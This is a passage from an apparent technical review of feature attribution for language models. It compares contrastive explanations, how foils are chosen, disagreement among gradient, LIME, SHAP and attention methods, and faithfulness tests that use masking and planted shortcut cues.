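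With leave-one-out, contrastive explanations led to 20 more correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong and 8 fewer when it was right. This may be because people tend to pick the sensible word unless an explanation gives them reason to doubt it. Such doubt would help people find errors, although an accuracy of 52.25% is barely better than chance. However, the statistical model in the appendix has the opposite pattern, with a gain where GPT-2 was right and a slight loss where it was wrong, so the study can't show where contrast helps.

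The students rated contrastive leave-one-out useful 18 percentage points more often than the ordinary version, but they guessed correctly only 1.5 points more often with it. Asking people whether an explanation helped them is evidently a poor substitute for testing whether it did.

The task also favoured contrastive explanations, because the students had to choose between two words and the contrastive explanation was about only those two. The ordinary explanation also covered everything that made the predicted word likely. This is a fair test for someone who already has two candidates in mind, but it doesn't show that contrast would help someone predict an output without being given the options, or predict how an edit would change the output.

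### Do people explain by contrast?

A common argument for contrastive explanations is that people naturally explain things by comparison. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, tested this argument with 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. They asked some annotators why the text described a person as, say, a surgeon, and others why it described a surgeon rather than a physician. Three annotators marked the relevant words for each question.

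Annotators marked about four words instead of eight when asked the contrastive question. In one surgeon's biography, they no longer marked "medical degree" or "Otolaryngology". But annotators who answered different questions agreed about as well as annotators who answered the same one. Cohen's kappa between the two groups ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 depending on the occupation, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

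Eberle and colleagues then compared the marked words with LRP scores from RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 models. Contrastive and ordinary scores matched the human choices about equally well, with overall differences of at most 0.06. They concluded that people don't necessarily explain by contrast.

One reason for this result is that the two kinds of score were often very similar. The next table gives their correlation on four datasets, where 1 means they rank the words identically. The ranges cover three sizes of each model.

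| Dataset | Labels | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | above 0.99 | – | – |
| DynaSent (sentiment) | 2, leaving out neutral | above 0.99 | – | – |
| BIOS (medical occupations) | 5 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.38–0.62 |
| DBpedia-Animals | 8 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.54–0.79 |

### Why the number of labels matters

With two labels, naming the foil adds almost nothing to the explanation. Each training example changes the two labels' weights in the last layer by equal and opposite amounts, so the two logits end up nearly opposite, $z_f \approx -z_t$. The logit difference is then about $2z_t$, which doubles every score in a linear method without changing their ranking.

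Something similar happens with more labels. If the logits of $K$ labels add up to roughly zero, then

$$z_t \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_k (z_t - z_k),$$

so an ordinary explanation of the target's logit is already an average of contrasts with all the other labels. For five occupations, that average may be close to the contrast the user wants. For the tens of thousands of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the average alternative is an arbitrary word, so shared evidence such as the "from" before "barking" still gets a high score.

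The results for T5 support this explanation, since its contrastive and ordinary scores differed the most. T5 outputs its label as text, so it has to score its whole vocabulary even when only five labels are valid.

But RoBERTa's two kinds of score were more alike with eight animal classes than with five occupations, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. How similar the labels are probably matters too. Little evidence would suggest both a bird and a fish, whereas "medical" could describe a physician, a surgeon or a nurse. Eberle and colleagues also found that the two kinds of explanation were more alike when the model was more certain of its answer. In one difficult biography of a nurse, the top word changed from "worked" to "abortion" when they added a foil.

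The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Yin and Neubig tested choices between similar words in a language model, where using a foil can remove a lot of evidence that the words share. Eberle and colleagues mostly tested classifiers, where there was less shared evidence to remove. They also measured whether explanations resemble people's own reasons, and they acknowledge that they didn't show people the explanations to test whether they were useful. An explanation that differs from a person's own reasons can still be useful, because the difference can teach that person something about the model.

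### Translation supplies its own foils

Translation suits contrastive explanations because the alternatives are often easy to name. In one of Yin and Neubig's examples, a model had translated "You cannot bring your dog here" into French as far as "Vous ne pouvez pas amener", and its next word was the polite "votre" rather than the familiar "ton". The ordinary explanation highlighted only English words, which don't show how formal the French should be. The contrastive one also highlighted "Vous" and "pouvez", the polite forms that "votre" has to match. The example is convincing, but they present only five.

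Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, ran a larger test on models that translate speech. An English speaker who says "I am curious" doesn't reveal their gender in words, but an Italian translation has to use either "curioso" (masculine) or "curiosa" (feminine). The researchers masked parts of the audio to see which parts affected the choice.

They tried two contrastive scores. The first, the difference in probabilities, produced almost the same explanations as the ordinary method, with a correlation of 0.93 for translation into French. The second was the target's share of the two probabilities, the score that Jacovi and colleagues used. Its correlation with the ordinary method was only 0.33.

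Conti and colleagues checked both scores by deleting the parts of the audio that each ranked highest. When they deleted the top 2 percent by the first score, the model produced either gendered form of the word in fewer than 20 percent of cases, so that score had found evidence for the word itself instead of for its gender. When they deleted the top 20 percent by the second score, the model still produced one of the two forms in over 30 percent of cases.

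Deleting the top 5 percent according to the second score changed more than 70 percent of the remaining feminine forms to masculine. Only about 30 percent of masculine forms ever became feminine. Conti and colleagues suggest that masculine may be the model's default, in which case deleting sound could not make it produce feminine forms.

When the foil is unlikely, the first score has the same weakness as Inseq's `contrast_prob_diff`. The second score avoids this weakness, so the first score's failure is not an argument against contrastive explanations.

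Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, tested newer language models, including versions of EuroLLM, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. They scored attention heads instead of input tokens, to find heads that would make the model choose the right word, such as a German pronoun, if those heads attended more strongly to a relevant part of the text.

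They first found these units slowly, by changing each unit's attention and measuring the translation model's accuracy. They then checked whether gradients ranked the same units highest, using average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Gradients of the correct word's log-probability scored between 0.0008 and 0.36 across seven settings. Gradients of the difference between the correct and wrong words' probabilities scored between 0.37 and 0.62, and did better in all seven.

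This result suggests that a log-probability can't replace a named foil, even though its gradient averages over every alternative. In six of the seven settings, Maka and colleagues got even better results with a variant that used only the examples where the model preferred the wrong word. But the test favours contrast, as Yin and Neubig's user study does, because accuracy here means ranking the correct word above specific wrong ones.

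### Explaining real failures

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* shows how hard it is to find a foil outside such prepared tests. The researchers collected failures of the small open Qwen3 models on four benchmarks and used AttnLRP to explain why the model preferred a wrong token to a better one. For each failure, they went through these steps:

1. Ask four large language models to find the first token where the answer goes wrong, and have people check the proposals on which at least two agree. This token is the target.
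2. Look through the model's ten most likely tokens at that position for one that would put the answer back on a correct path. If there is none, try the ten most likely tokens of a stronger model, and then a person's suggestion. This token is the foil.
3. Keep the pair only if the target's logit exceeds the foil's by more than 1, which means that the model considers the target at least 2.7 times as likely.

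Most failures didn't survive this process:

| Benchmark | Task | Model | Failures | Usable pair | No foil found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | multi-step tasks with tools | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | mathematics problems | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | writing code | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

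Foils are missing partly because of the strict rule that substituting the foil must make the answer correct. A weak model may go wrong again a few words later, whichever token one substitutes. For code, the researchers also couldn't identify the first wrong token in 43.3 percent of failures. A program can fail because its whole approach is wrong, rather than because of a single token.

Even where the language models agreed, they often agreed only roughly. At least two chose exactly the same token in 56 to 74 percent of cases on the three benchmarks with published figures, and chose tokens within three positions of each other in 87 to 89 percent. That would be close enough to point a person to the right phrase, but a contrastive explanation can change completely if the target moves by one token.

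Some failures had clear explanations. One prompt asked for a travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". With " and" as the foil (the alternative token used for comparison), the word "commas" in the instruction should have had a negative score, counting against the comma. Its score was clearly negative in the larger Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B. On all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was that the models gave too little weight to relevant tokens.

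In other cases, the model gave too much weight to a misleading token. In a coding task, it had to list the even digits between two numbers given in either order. It started its range at "a" instead of the smaller number, and an irrelevant "(a" in the prompt got a high score.

When token scores didn't explain a failure, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which traces relevance between the model's internal states from layer to layer. In one case, the model should have written "<<" but wrote "First". The graph showed that evidence for "<<" jumped at layer 16, but contributions in later layers put "First" back ahead.

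Token scores explained 34 of 57 failures (60 percent) on the three benchmarks other than GAIA2. In the first round of labelling, the researchers found an explanation from either token scores or graphs in 18 of 21 IFEval cases, 12 of 19 EvalPlus cases and 5 of 16 MATH cases. Neither method explained about 38 percent of cases, and very few were explained only by graphs. These shares are approximate because the researchers later discussed their criteria and relabelled some cases. The appendix describes the 57 as all the usable failures on these benchmarks, but the percentages in the table imply about 145.

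Mathematics had the highest share of usable pairs and the fewest explanations. In one case, the model had to compute $1.0175^{20}$, which is about 1.41, but after writing "1.4" it preferred "0" to "1" as the next digit. Token scores can show whether the model used the numbers in the question, but not where its calculation went wrong. The researchers suggest tracing individual neurons but leave this to future work.

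Whether a heat map "explains" a failure is also a matter of judgment. The two annotators agreed on the type of outcome in only 47 to 71 percent of cases before discussing their criteria. Afterwards, they agreed on 88 percent of 34 coding failures. They already knew the right answer, so they may have seen an explanation in scores that wouldn't have led anyone else to the cause.

A masking test gives firmer evidence that the scores are related to the model's behaviour. For 60 failures, the researchers masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice:

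| Method | Average tokens masked | Wrong token displaced |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP (another LRP variant) | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

Getting the model to drop a wrong token is easier than getting it to answer correctly, because it may just make a different mistake. The test also lacks comparisons with randomly chosen tokens and with ordinary, non-contrastive scores, so it supports AttnLRP over plain gradients but doesn't show that the foil made any difference. The paper reports no other test of contrastive against ordinary explanations.

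The researchers also used contrast to follow the same failures across model sizes and during training. They explained the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B again in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions, and studied a separate set of failures at successive stages of training for Olmo-3-7B-Think, another open model. As the models improved, the scores of the instruction, the question and the answer so far shifted towards the foil, the better token. For Olmo, the largest shift came early, between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of training on example answers.

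Part of this shift is arithmetic. The scores add up, at least approximately, to the logit difference, so their total must fall as the model comes to prefer the foil. The change in the instruction's score is more informative. As Qwen3 grew, the instruction went from slightly favouring the error to opposing it. The scores can be compared across model sizes because the target and foil stay fixed.

### Choosing the foil

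People often have a foil in mind without saying so. Someone who asks why an assistant recommended a train may mean "instead of a flight" or "instead of staying at home". *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which analyses the structure of why-questions, distinguishes this kind of question from one that compares two situations, such as "Why did it recommend a train to me but a flight to my colleague?"

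The explanation depends on the foil, but choosing between near-equivalent foils seems to change it only modestly. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* tried three additional foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same. This is reassuring for a developer who has to choose between several acceptable corrections, but it is little evidence about foils that stand for different questions.

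There are at least three sensible ways to choose:

- **The correct output** suits a developer who is investigating an error, provided that there is one and it differs at an identifiable token.
- **The model's second choice** is always available and is often a close competitor, but it may be only a synonym or a different spelling.
- **The output the user expected** answers the user's actual question, even if the model considered that output very unlikely.

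In all of these studies, the foil came from the researchers or their test data. None tested whether people learn more when they choose the foil themselves.

The choice of foil matters most when the explanation is meant to hold someone to account. A company using the profession classifier that Jacovi and colleagues examined could explain the label "paralegal" with "composer" as the foil instead of "attorney", and truthfully report that gender hardly mattered. The person affected by the decision, or an auditor, should therefore be able to choose the foil and try several.

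Whoever chooses the foil should also state it next to the scores. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that the meaning of an attribution score for generated text depends on what one is trying to explain. Its main example is whether earlier generated tokens count as inputs or as part of the output, but the argument also applies to the foil. Labelling a heat map "why paralegal and not composer?" instead of "why paralegal?" lets readers see the comparison and object to it.

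## Do methods in the same category agree?

Methods in the same category often disagree, especially on transformers. Two gradient-based methods can differ from each other as much as either differs from LIME or attention. Methods produce the most similar scores when they share most of their calculation. A method's category is also a poor predictor of its faithfulness. A small choice within one method, such as how to reduce a gradient to one number, can move it from the top of a faithfulness test to the bottom.

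### Do two methods rank the tokens alike?

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten et al., 2022) compares attention scores with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP. One approximation, GradientSHAP, builds on Integrated Gradients, and the other, DeepSHAP, on DeepLIFT. The paper uses these methods to explain the predictions of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and of an older LSTM network. Two of the five datasets contain film reviews, and in the other three the model has to compare two sentences or questions.

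Their measure, Kendall's τ, looks at every pair of tokens in a text. It is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The table averages their published results over the five datasets:

| Methods compared | DistilBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.82 |
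| DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients or GradientSHAP with DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| LIME with any of these four | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Attention with any of these four | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Attention with LIME | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The usual categories fit the LSTM results fairly well. The four methods that use a backward pass agreed most with one another, less with LIME, and least with attention. The DistilBERT results don't show this pattern. The Inseq library groups Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT, but their average correlation on DistilBERT was 0.11, which means they ordered only about 56 percent of token pairs the same way. Integrated Gradients agreed slightly more with LIME (0.17) and attention (0.13).

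Agreement also depends on the task. On the LSTM, the correlation between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.65 for long film reviews and 0.21 for pairs of questions.

Kendall's τ probably overstates the disagreement a reader would see, because it counts the order of every token, including the many words that no method scores highly. In one film review, almost every method highlighted "technically", yet the average correlation was 0.01. This can't explain why DistilBERT's results are so much lower than the LSTM's, though, because both models were tested on the same datasets.

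### Multiplying by the input splits the gradient methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that some gradient methods disagreed with others. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They first tested the methods on a neural network that uses seven features, such as age and number of earlier offences, to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend.

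On this task, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. All other pairs of these four methods disagreed. Agreement evidently depended more on whether the methods multiplied by the input than on whether they used gradients. This fits Lyu and colleagues' distinction between responsiveness and contribution.

Krishna and colleagues also explained an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic. They compared each method's 11 highest-scoring words, about a quarter of an average text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10 percent of positions held the same word. This measure is strict. If two lists differ only by an extra word at the top of one, every other word in that list moves down a place and the rank agreement is zero.

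A more lenient measure is the share of top words that two lists have in common, in any order. The plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61 percent of their top words, while random lists would share about 25 percent. The two methods therefore overlap clearly on text, though they disagreed about the defendants.

LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, but on the news task LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27 and KernelSHAP's was 0.11. On images, where both scored whole regions, their rank correlation with each other was 0.90.

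Disagreement is also a practical problem. Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had often run into it. In a separate study, 25 people compared conflicting explanations of the model for defendants. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in 7.0 percent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, which don't show whether its scores are right for a particular model.

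### Do methods agree more on phrases than on words?

Two methods may highlight different words in the same phrase. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, tested this with DistilBERT on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A program divided the sentences into syntactic spans, short phrases such as "the ships" or "are standing".

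The clearest example involves phrases made of an article and a noun. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of these phrases, and gradient × input selected the article in 899 of those. The methods disagree on these 899 phrases if single words are compared, but agree if spans are compared.

For each pair of methods, Kamp and colleagues scored the tokens that at least one method had selected as important, counting a token as 1 if both methods selected it and ½ if only one did. The average was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans, which means that both methods selected about 22 percent of the tokens that either selected, and about 38 percent of the spans.

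Methods that select at random also agree more often on spans than on tokens, because there are fewer spans to choose from. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans. The observed agreement was 0.61 and 0.69, so the advantage over chance rose from 0.07 to 0.12. However, the chance estimates assume that each method selects four tokens, while the observed results come from a rule that lets the number vary. For one method, that rule selected more than seven tokens on average.

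A later test in the same paper, which compares each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores, fits the rule better. Chance agreement in this test averages about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans, which puts the methods' actual agreement only 0.03 above chance in each case. Comparing spans makes methods look more alike, but it is doubtful how much of the increase reflects agreement about how the model works.

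The methods also differ in the kinds of words they select. For gradient × input and two versions of Integrated Gradients (with and without multiplication by the input), about 10 percent of the top four tokens were punctuation. The plain gradient's selections were more like those of LIME, another SHAP variant and human annotators. Of 36 statistical comparisons between these two groups, 25 showed a significant difference, while no comparison within a group did.

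Grouping the methods by the words they select does not reproduce the usual categories. The two perturbation methods, LIME and the SHAP variant, agreed best with each other, at 0.78 for tokens. But the plain gradient's closest match, at 0.68, was one of those two, not another gradient method.

Gradient × input and the unmultiplied version of Integrated Gradients often agreed with other methods no better than with shuffled scores. When Kamp and colleagues selected the top tokens using only positive scores, every method agreed with the others more than chance would predict, so some of the earlier disagreement had come from the original selection rule.

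### Which methods find the words a model uses?

Comparing methods can't show which is wrong. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) therefore tested faithfulness by masking tokens in steps of 10 percent, starting with the highest scores, until all were masked. The faster a model's performance fell, the more faithful they considered the scores. They tested BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets.

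Gradient-based methods did best. LIME, leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values were considerably less faithful and took more time, but their scores better indicated how confident the model was.

Atanasova and colleagues also tried reducing each token's list of gradient values to one score with either an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or a mean. For BERT on sentence pairs, gradient × input averaged 0.80 over their five quality measures with the norm and 0.36 with the mean, compared with 0.20 for random scores. These averages include agreement with human annotators and other properties, so they aren't faithfulness scores, but they show how much the choice between norm and mean can matter.

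A second kind of test plants the right answer in the training data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Invent a cue that determines the label. It can be one special token, a token that counts only if another is present, or a pair of tokens whose order matters.
2. Insert the cue into copies of real texts, label those texts by the cue, and add them to the original training data.
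3. Train a model on the mixture and check that it follows the cue almost perfectly in new texts.
4. Check that a model trained without the cue does no better than chance on those texts, so that no other word gives the answer away.
5. Score the tokens with each method and measure precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue.

They did this for BERT and an LSTM on two film review datasets and one of toxic comments. With three types of cue, that makes nine tests per model. The table averages the published precision over the nine:

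| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask baseline (BERT) or unknown-word baseline (LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 100 altered texts | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.83 | 0.85 |

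On BERT, the best and worst results both come from gradient methods, with LIME in between. Knowing that a method uses gradients therefore barely helps a developer predict whether it will find the cue. The ranking also changes with the model, as the gradient norm is the best choice for BERT but one of the worst for the LSTM.

The two versions of the plain gradient differ only in the last step, which reduces each token's gradient to a single score by taking either a norm or a mean. If a token's gradient is $(3, -3)$, its L1 norm is 6 but its mean is 0, so the mean can give a score of 0 to a token that strongly affects the output. In the toxic comments, BERT's cue tokens were at the very top of the ranking with a norm, but with a mean a developer would have had to read down about 43 to 74 places on average to find them all.

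In BERT, the values should cancel completely. An early step subtracts the average of each embedding's entries from every entry, so adding the same number to all of them has no effect on the output. The entries of each token's gradient before this step must therefore add up to zero, and their mean contains only rounding error. Rounding errors tend to be larger where the gradient is larger, which may be why the mean can still be used to find the cue in some texts.

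Bastings and colleagues think this choice also explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean, found planted single-token cues in film reviews only 12 to 13 percent of the time.

The two faithfulness studies seem to disagree about gradient × input on BERT because they use the same name for different calculations. Atanasova and colleagues found it among the best methods when they took a norm of the products, but it did badly when they took the mean. Bastings and colleagues used the usual dot product and found it among the worst. A dot product is the sum of the products, so it ranks tokens exactly as their mean does, and the two studies therefore agree about this version.

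The planted cues provide the best evidence here about what a model used, but they test only whether a method can find the one or two tokens that determine the label, not whether it can divide credit among many weak clues. The gradient norm can therefore succeed even though it has no sign. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once and used only tasks with two labels.

### Does more computation buy more faithful scores?

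On BERT, the gradient norm identified the planted cues more reliably than LIME did with 3,000 runs, and it used about a thousandth of the computation. Integrated Gradients with 1,000 steps takes about as much computation as LIME with 3,000 runs. With a baseline of zeros, its published precision was identical to that of gradient × input in all nine tests.

On the LSTM, Integrated Gradients and LIME clearly beat the gradient norm, which needs less computation. But gradient × input needs as little computation as the norm and came within 0.06 of the best average.

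Extra computation can improve a method's results. Raising the number of altered texts for LIME from 100 to 1,000 increased its average precision on BERT from 0.68 to 0.82, but raising it to 3,000 added only another 0.01. For Integrated Gradients, raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference in most settings. Using enough computation to get stable scores makes sense, but stability doesn't make up for a poor baseline or a poor way of combining gradients.

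Results on newer models are consistent with this, though the evidence is thin. In the masking test from *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, the LRP variants AttnLRP and CP-LRP needed about half as many masked tokens as a plain gradient. All three methods use a single backward pass, so the improvement came from better rules for that pass. The two LRP variants also performed alike, so in this case the category did predict the outcome.

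Rezaee and colleagues compared methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With access to probabilities, LIME did only slightly better on their main measure than removing one sentence at a time, even though LIME needs far more model runs for a typical prompt.

Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, recommends Integrated Gradients over attention rollout and a version of KernelSHAP. The experiments use short film reviews and DistilBERT, which is not a large language model. Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and gave stable scores. Rollout was fastest but gave more weight to punctuation and other structural tokens, and the SHAP scores changed with the background data.

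The stability results are useful, but the study offers little evidence about faithfulness. Kancharla judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction, and didn't test whether removing them changed it. If DistilBERT had relied on punctuation, rollout would have been faithful in highlighting it but would still have received a low rating.

### Why faithfulness tests conflict

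A deletion test favours methods that define importance by deletion. If the test removes only the top-ranked token and measures how far the output falls, no method can beat leave-one-out, because leave-one-out ranks first the token whose removal lowers the output most. This assumes that the test and leave-one-out remove tokens in the same way.

This advantage can disappear when the test removes several tokens at once. Suppose a model outputs 0.95 for the review "A great film. I love it." Removing only "great" or only "love" changes nothing, removing both lowers the output by 0.90, and removing "film" lowers it by 0.02. Leave-one-out ranks "film" first, while Shapley values rank "great" and "love" first.

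| Tokens removed | Fall with leave-one-out | Fall with Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Each method performs best in one version of the test, although the model and the scores stay the same. This may help explain why leave-one-out did poorly in Atanasova and colleagues' masking test, which removed at least a tenth of the tokens each time. They also replaced tokens with a mask in the test but with zeros when computing the leave-one-out scores, so the scores and the test represented a missing word differently.

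The choice of replacement also affects the results of planted-cue tests. LIME usually found more cues when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT had seen the unknown-word token, but not the mask token, while learning the task. This fits Hase and colleagues' argument that scores become unreliable when the altered texts are unlike the training data.

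Tests against human annotations have a different bias, since they favor scores that people find sensible. Their results also conflict. Kamp and colleagues report that two studies, one by Atanasova and colleagues and a 2022 study by Attanasio and colleagues, reached opposite conclusions about which methods best match people's choices.

### Is agreement evidence of correctness?

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against attention partly because it correlated weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores. Neely and colleagues object that this treats other methods as a standard, even though those methods also disagree with one another on transformers. An earlier version of their study, *Order in the Court*, also found that the methods disagreed in most cases. If LIME and DeepLIFT barely correlate with each other, we can learn little about attention from its failure to correlate with them.

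Neely and colleagues also doubt that every prediction has one ideal ranking. If two words together reveal that one sentence contradicts another, it isn't clear which word should rank first. They advise practitioners to try several methods and have people check which explanations match human intuition. This check is a reasonable way to find a readable explanation, but it would favour plausible scores over faithful ones. They suggest combining it with measures such as those of Atanasova and colleagues.

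Kamp and colleagues argue that when two methods work in different ways and reach the same result, the result is more likely to be right, just as a scientific finding is more credible when a different experiment confirms it. They accept that the argument fails if the methods are similar by design.

Their condition is hard to meet. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline performed identically on BERT's planted cues, and in one test both had a precision of only 0.29. A developer who saw them agree would have gained false confidence. Agreement between LIME and a gradient norm would be better evidence, because their calculations have less in common, but both could still miss an effect that involves several words.

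Developers can also build agreement into a model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets them control how much explanation methods disagree when they train it. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement would then show only that the training worked. Developers would still have to test whether the scores are faithful.

The best defence of methods that disagree is that they measure different things. Leave-one-out and Shapley values gave "good" in "not good" opposite signs because leave-one-out measures the effect of a single edit, while Shapley values average over many. Bastings and colleagues likewise expect scores to differ when methods define importance differently. On this view, disagreement is a fault only if two methods are supposed to measure the same thing.

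This defence explains much of the disagreement, including the split between gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, but not all of it. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP are both meant to approximate SHAP values, but their average correlation on DistilBERT was 0.09. At least one of them must have been a poor approximation, unless they represented missing words differently. The defence explains the results with planted cues even less well, because a token that alone determines the label should rank first under any sensible definition of importance.

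### A limit on what scores can reveal

Even perfectly computed scores may not answer a user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a result of this kind for methods that are linear in the model and have completeness, relative to one baseline or an average over several. Linear means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values have both properties. A user who sees only such scores may, in the worst case, do no better than guessing how the output would respond to changes near the actual input. This result applies when the possible models include ones that behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, as neural networks can.

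Two models with a single input show why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B is $f(x) = 3x$ up to $x = \tfrac12$ and $f(x) = 2 - x$ after that, so its output rises to 1.5 and then falls. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both cases. But a slight increase in the input raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B, so the score can't be used to predict the direction of the change.

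In both models, a score of 1 correctly measures how much the output changed between the baseline and the input, so the theorem doesn't imply that the scores are wrong. It concerns the worst case, so it also doesn't imply that the scores mislead for every trained model. If the model is known to be linear, they do reveal how it responds. The theorem doesn't cover methods without completeness, such as the gradient norm and leave-one-out, but this doesn't make those methods reliable.

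A user can still find out how a model responds to a particular change. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that, once the user has defined the question precisely, running the model on altered inputs can work better than a complicated attribution method. For example, to find out whether a review would still count as negative without the word "not", a user can delete the word and run the model again.
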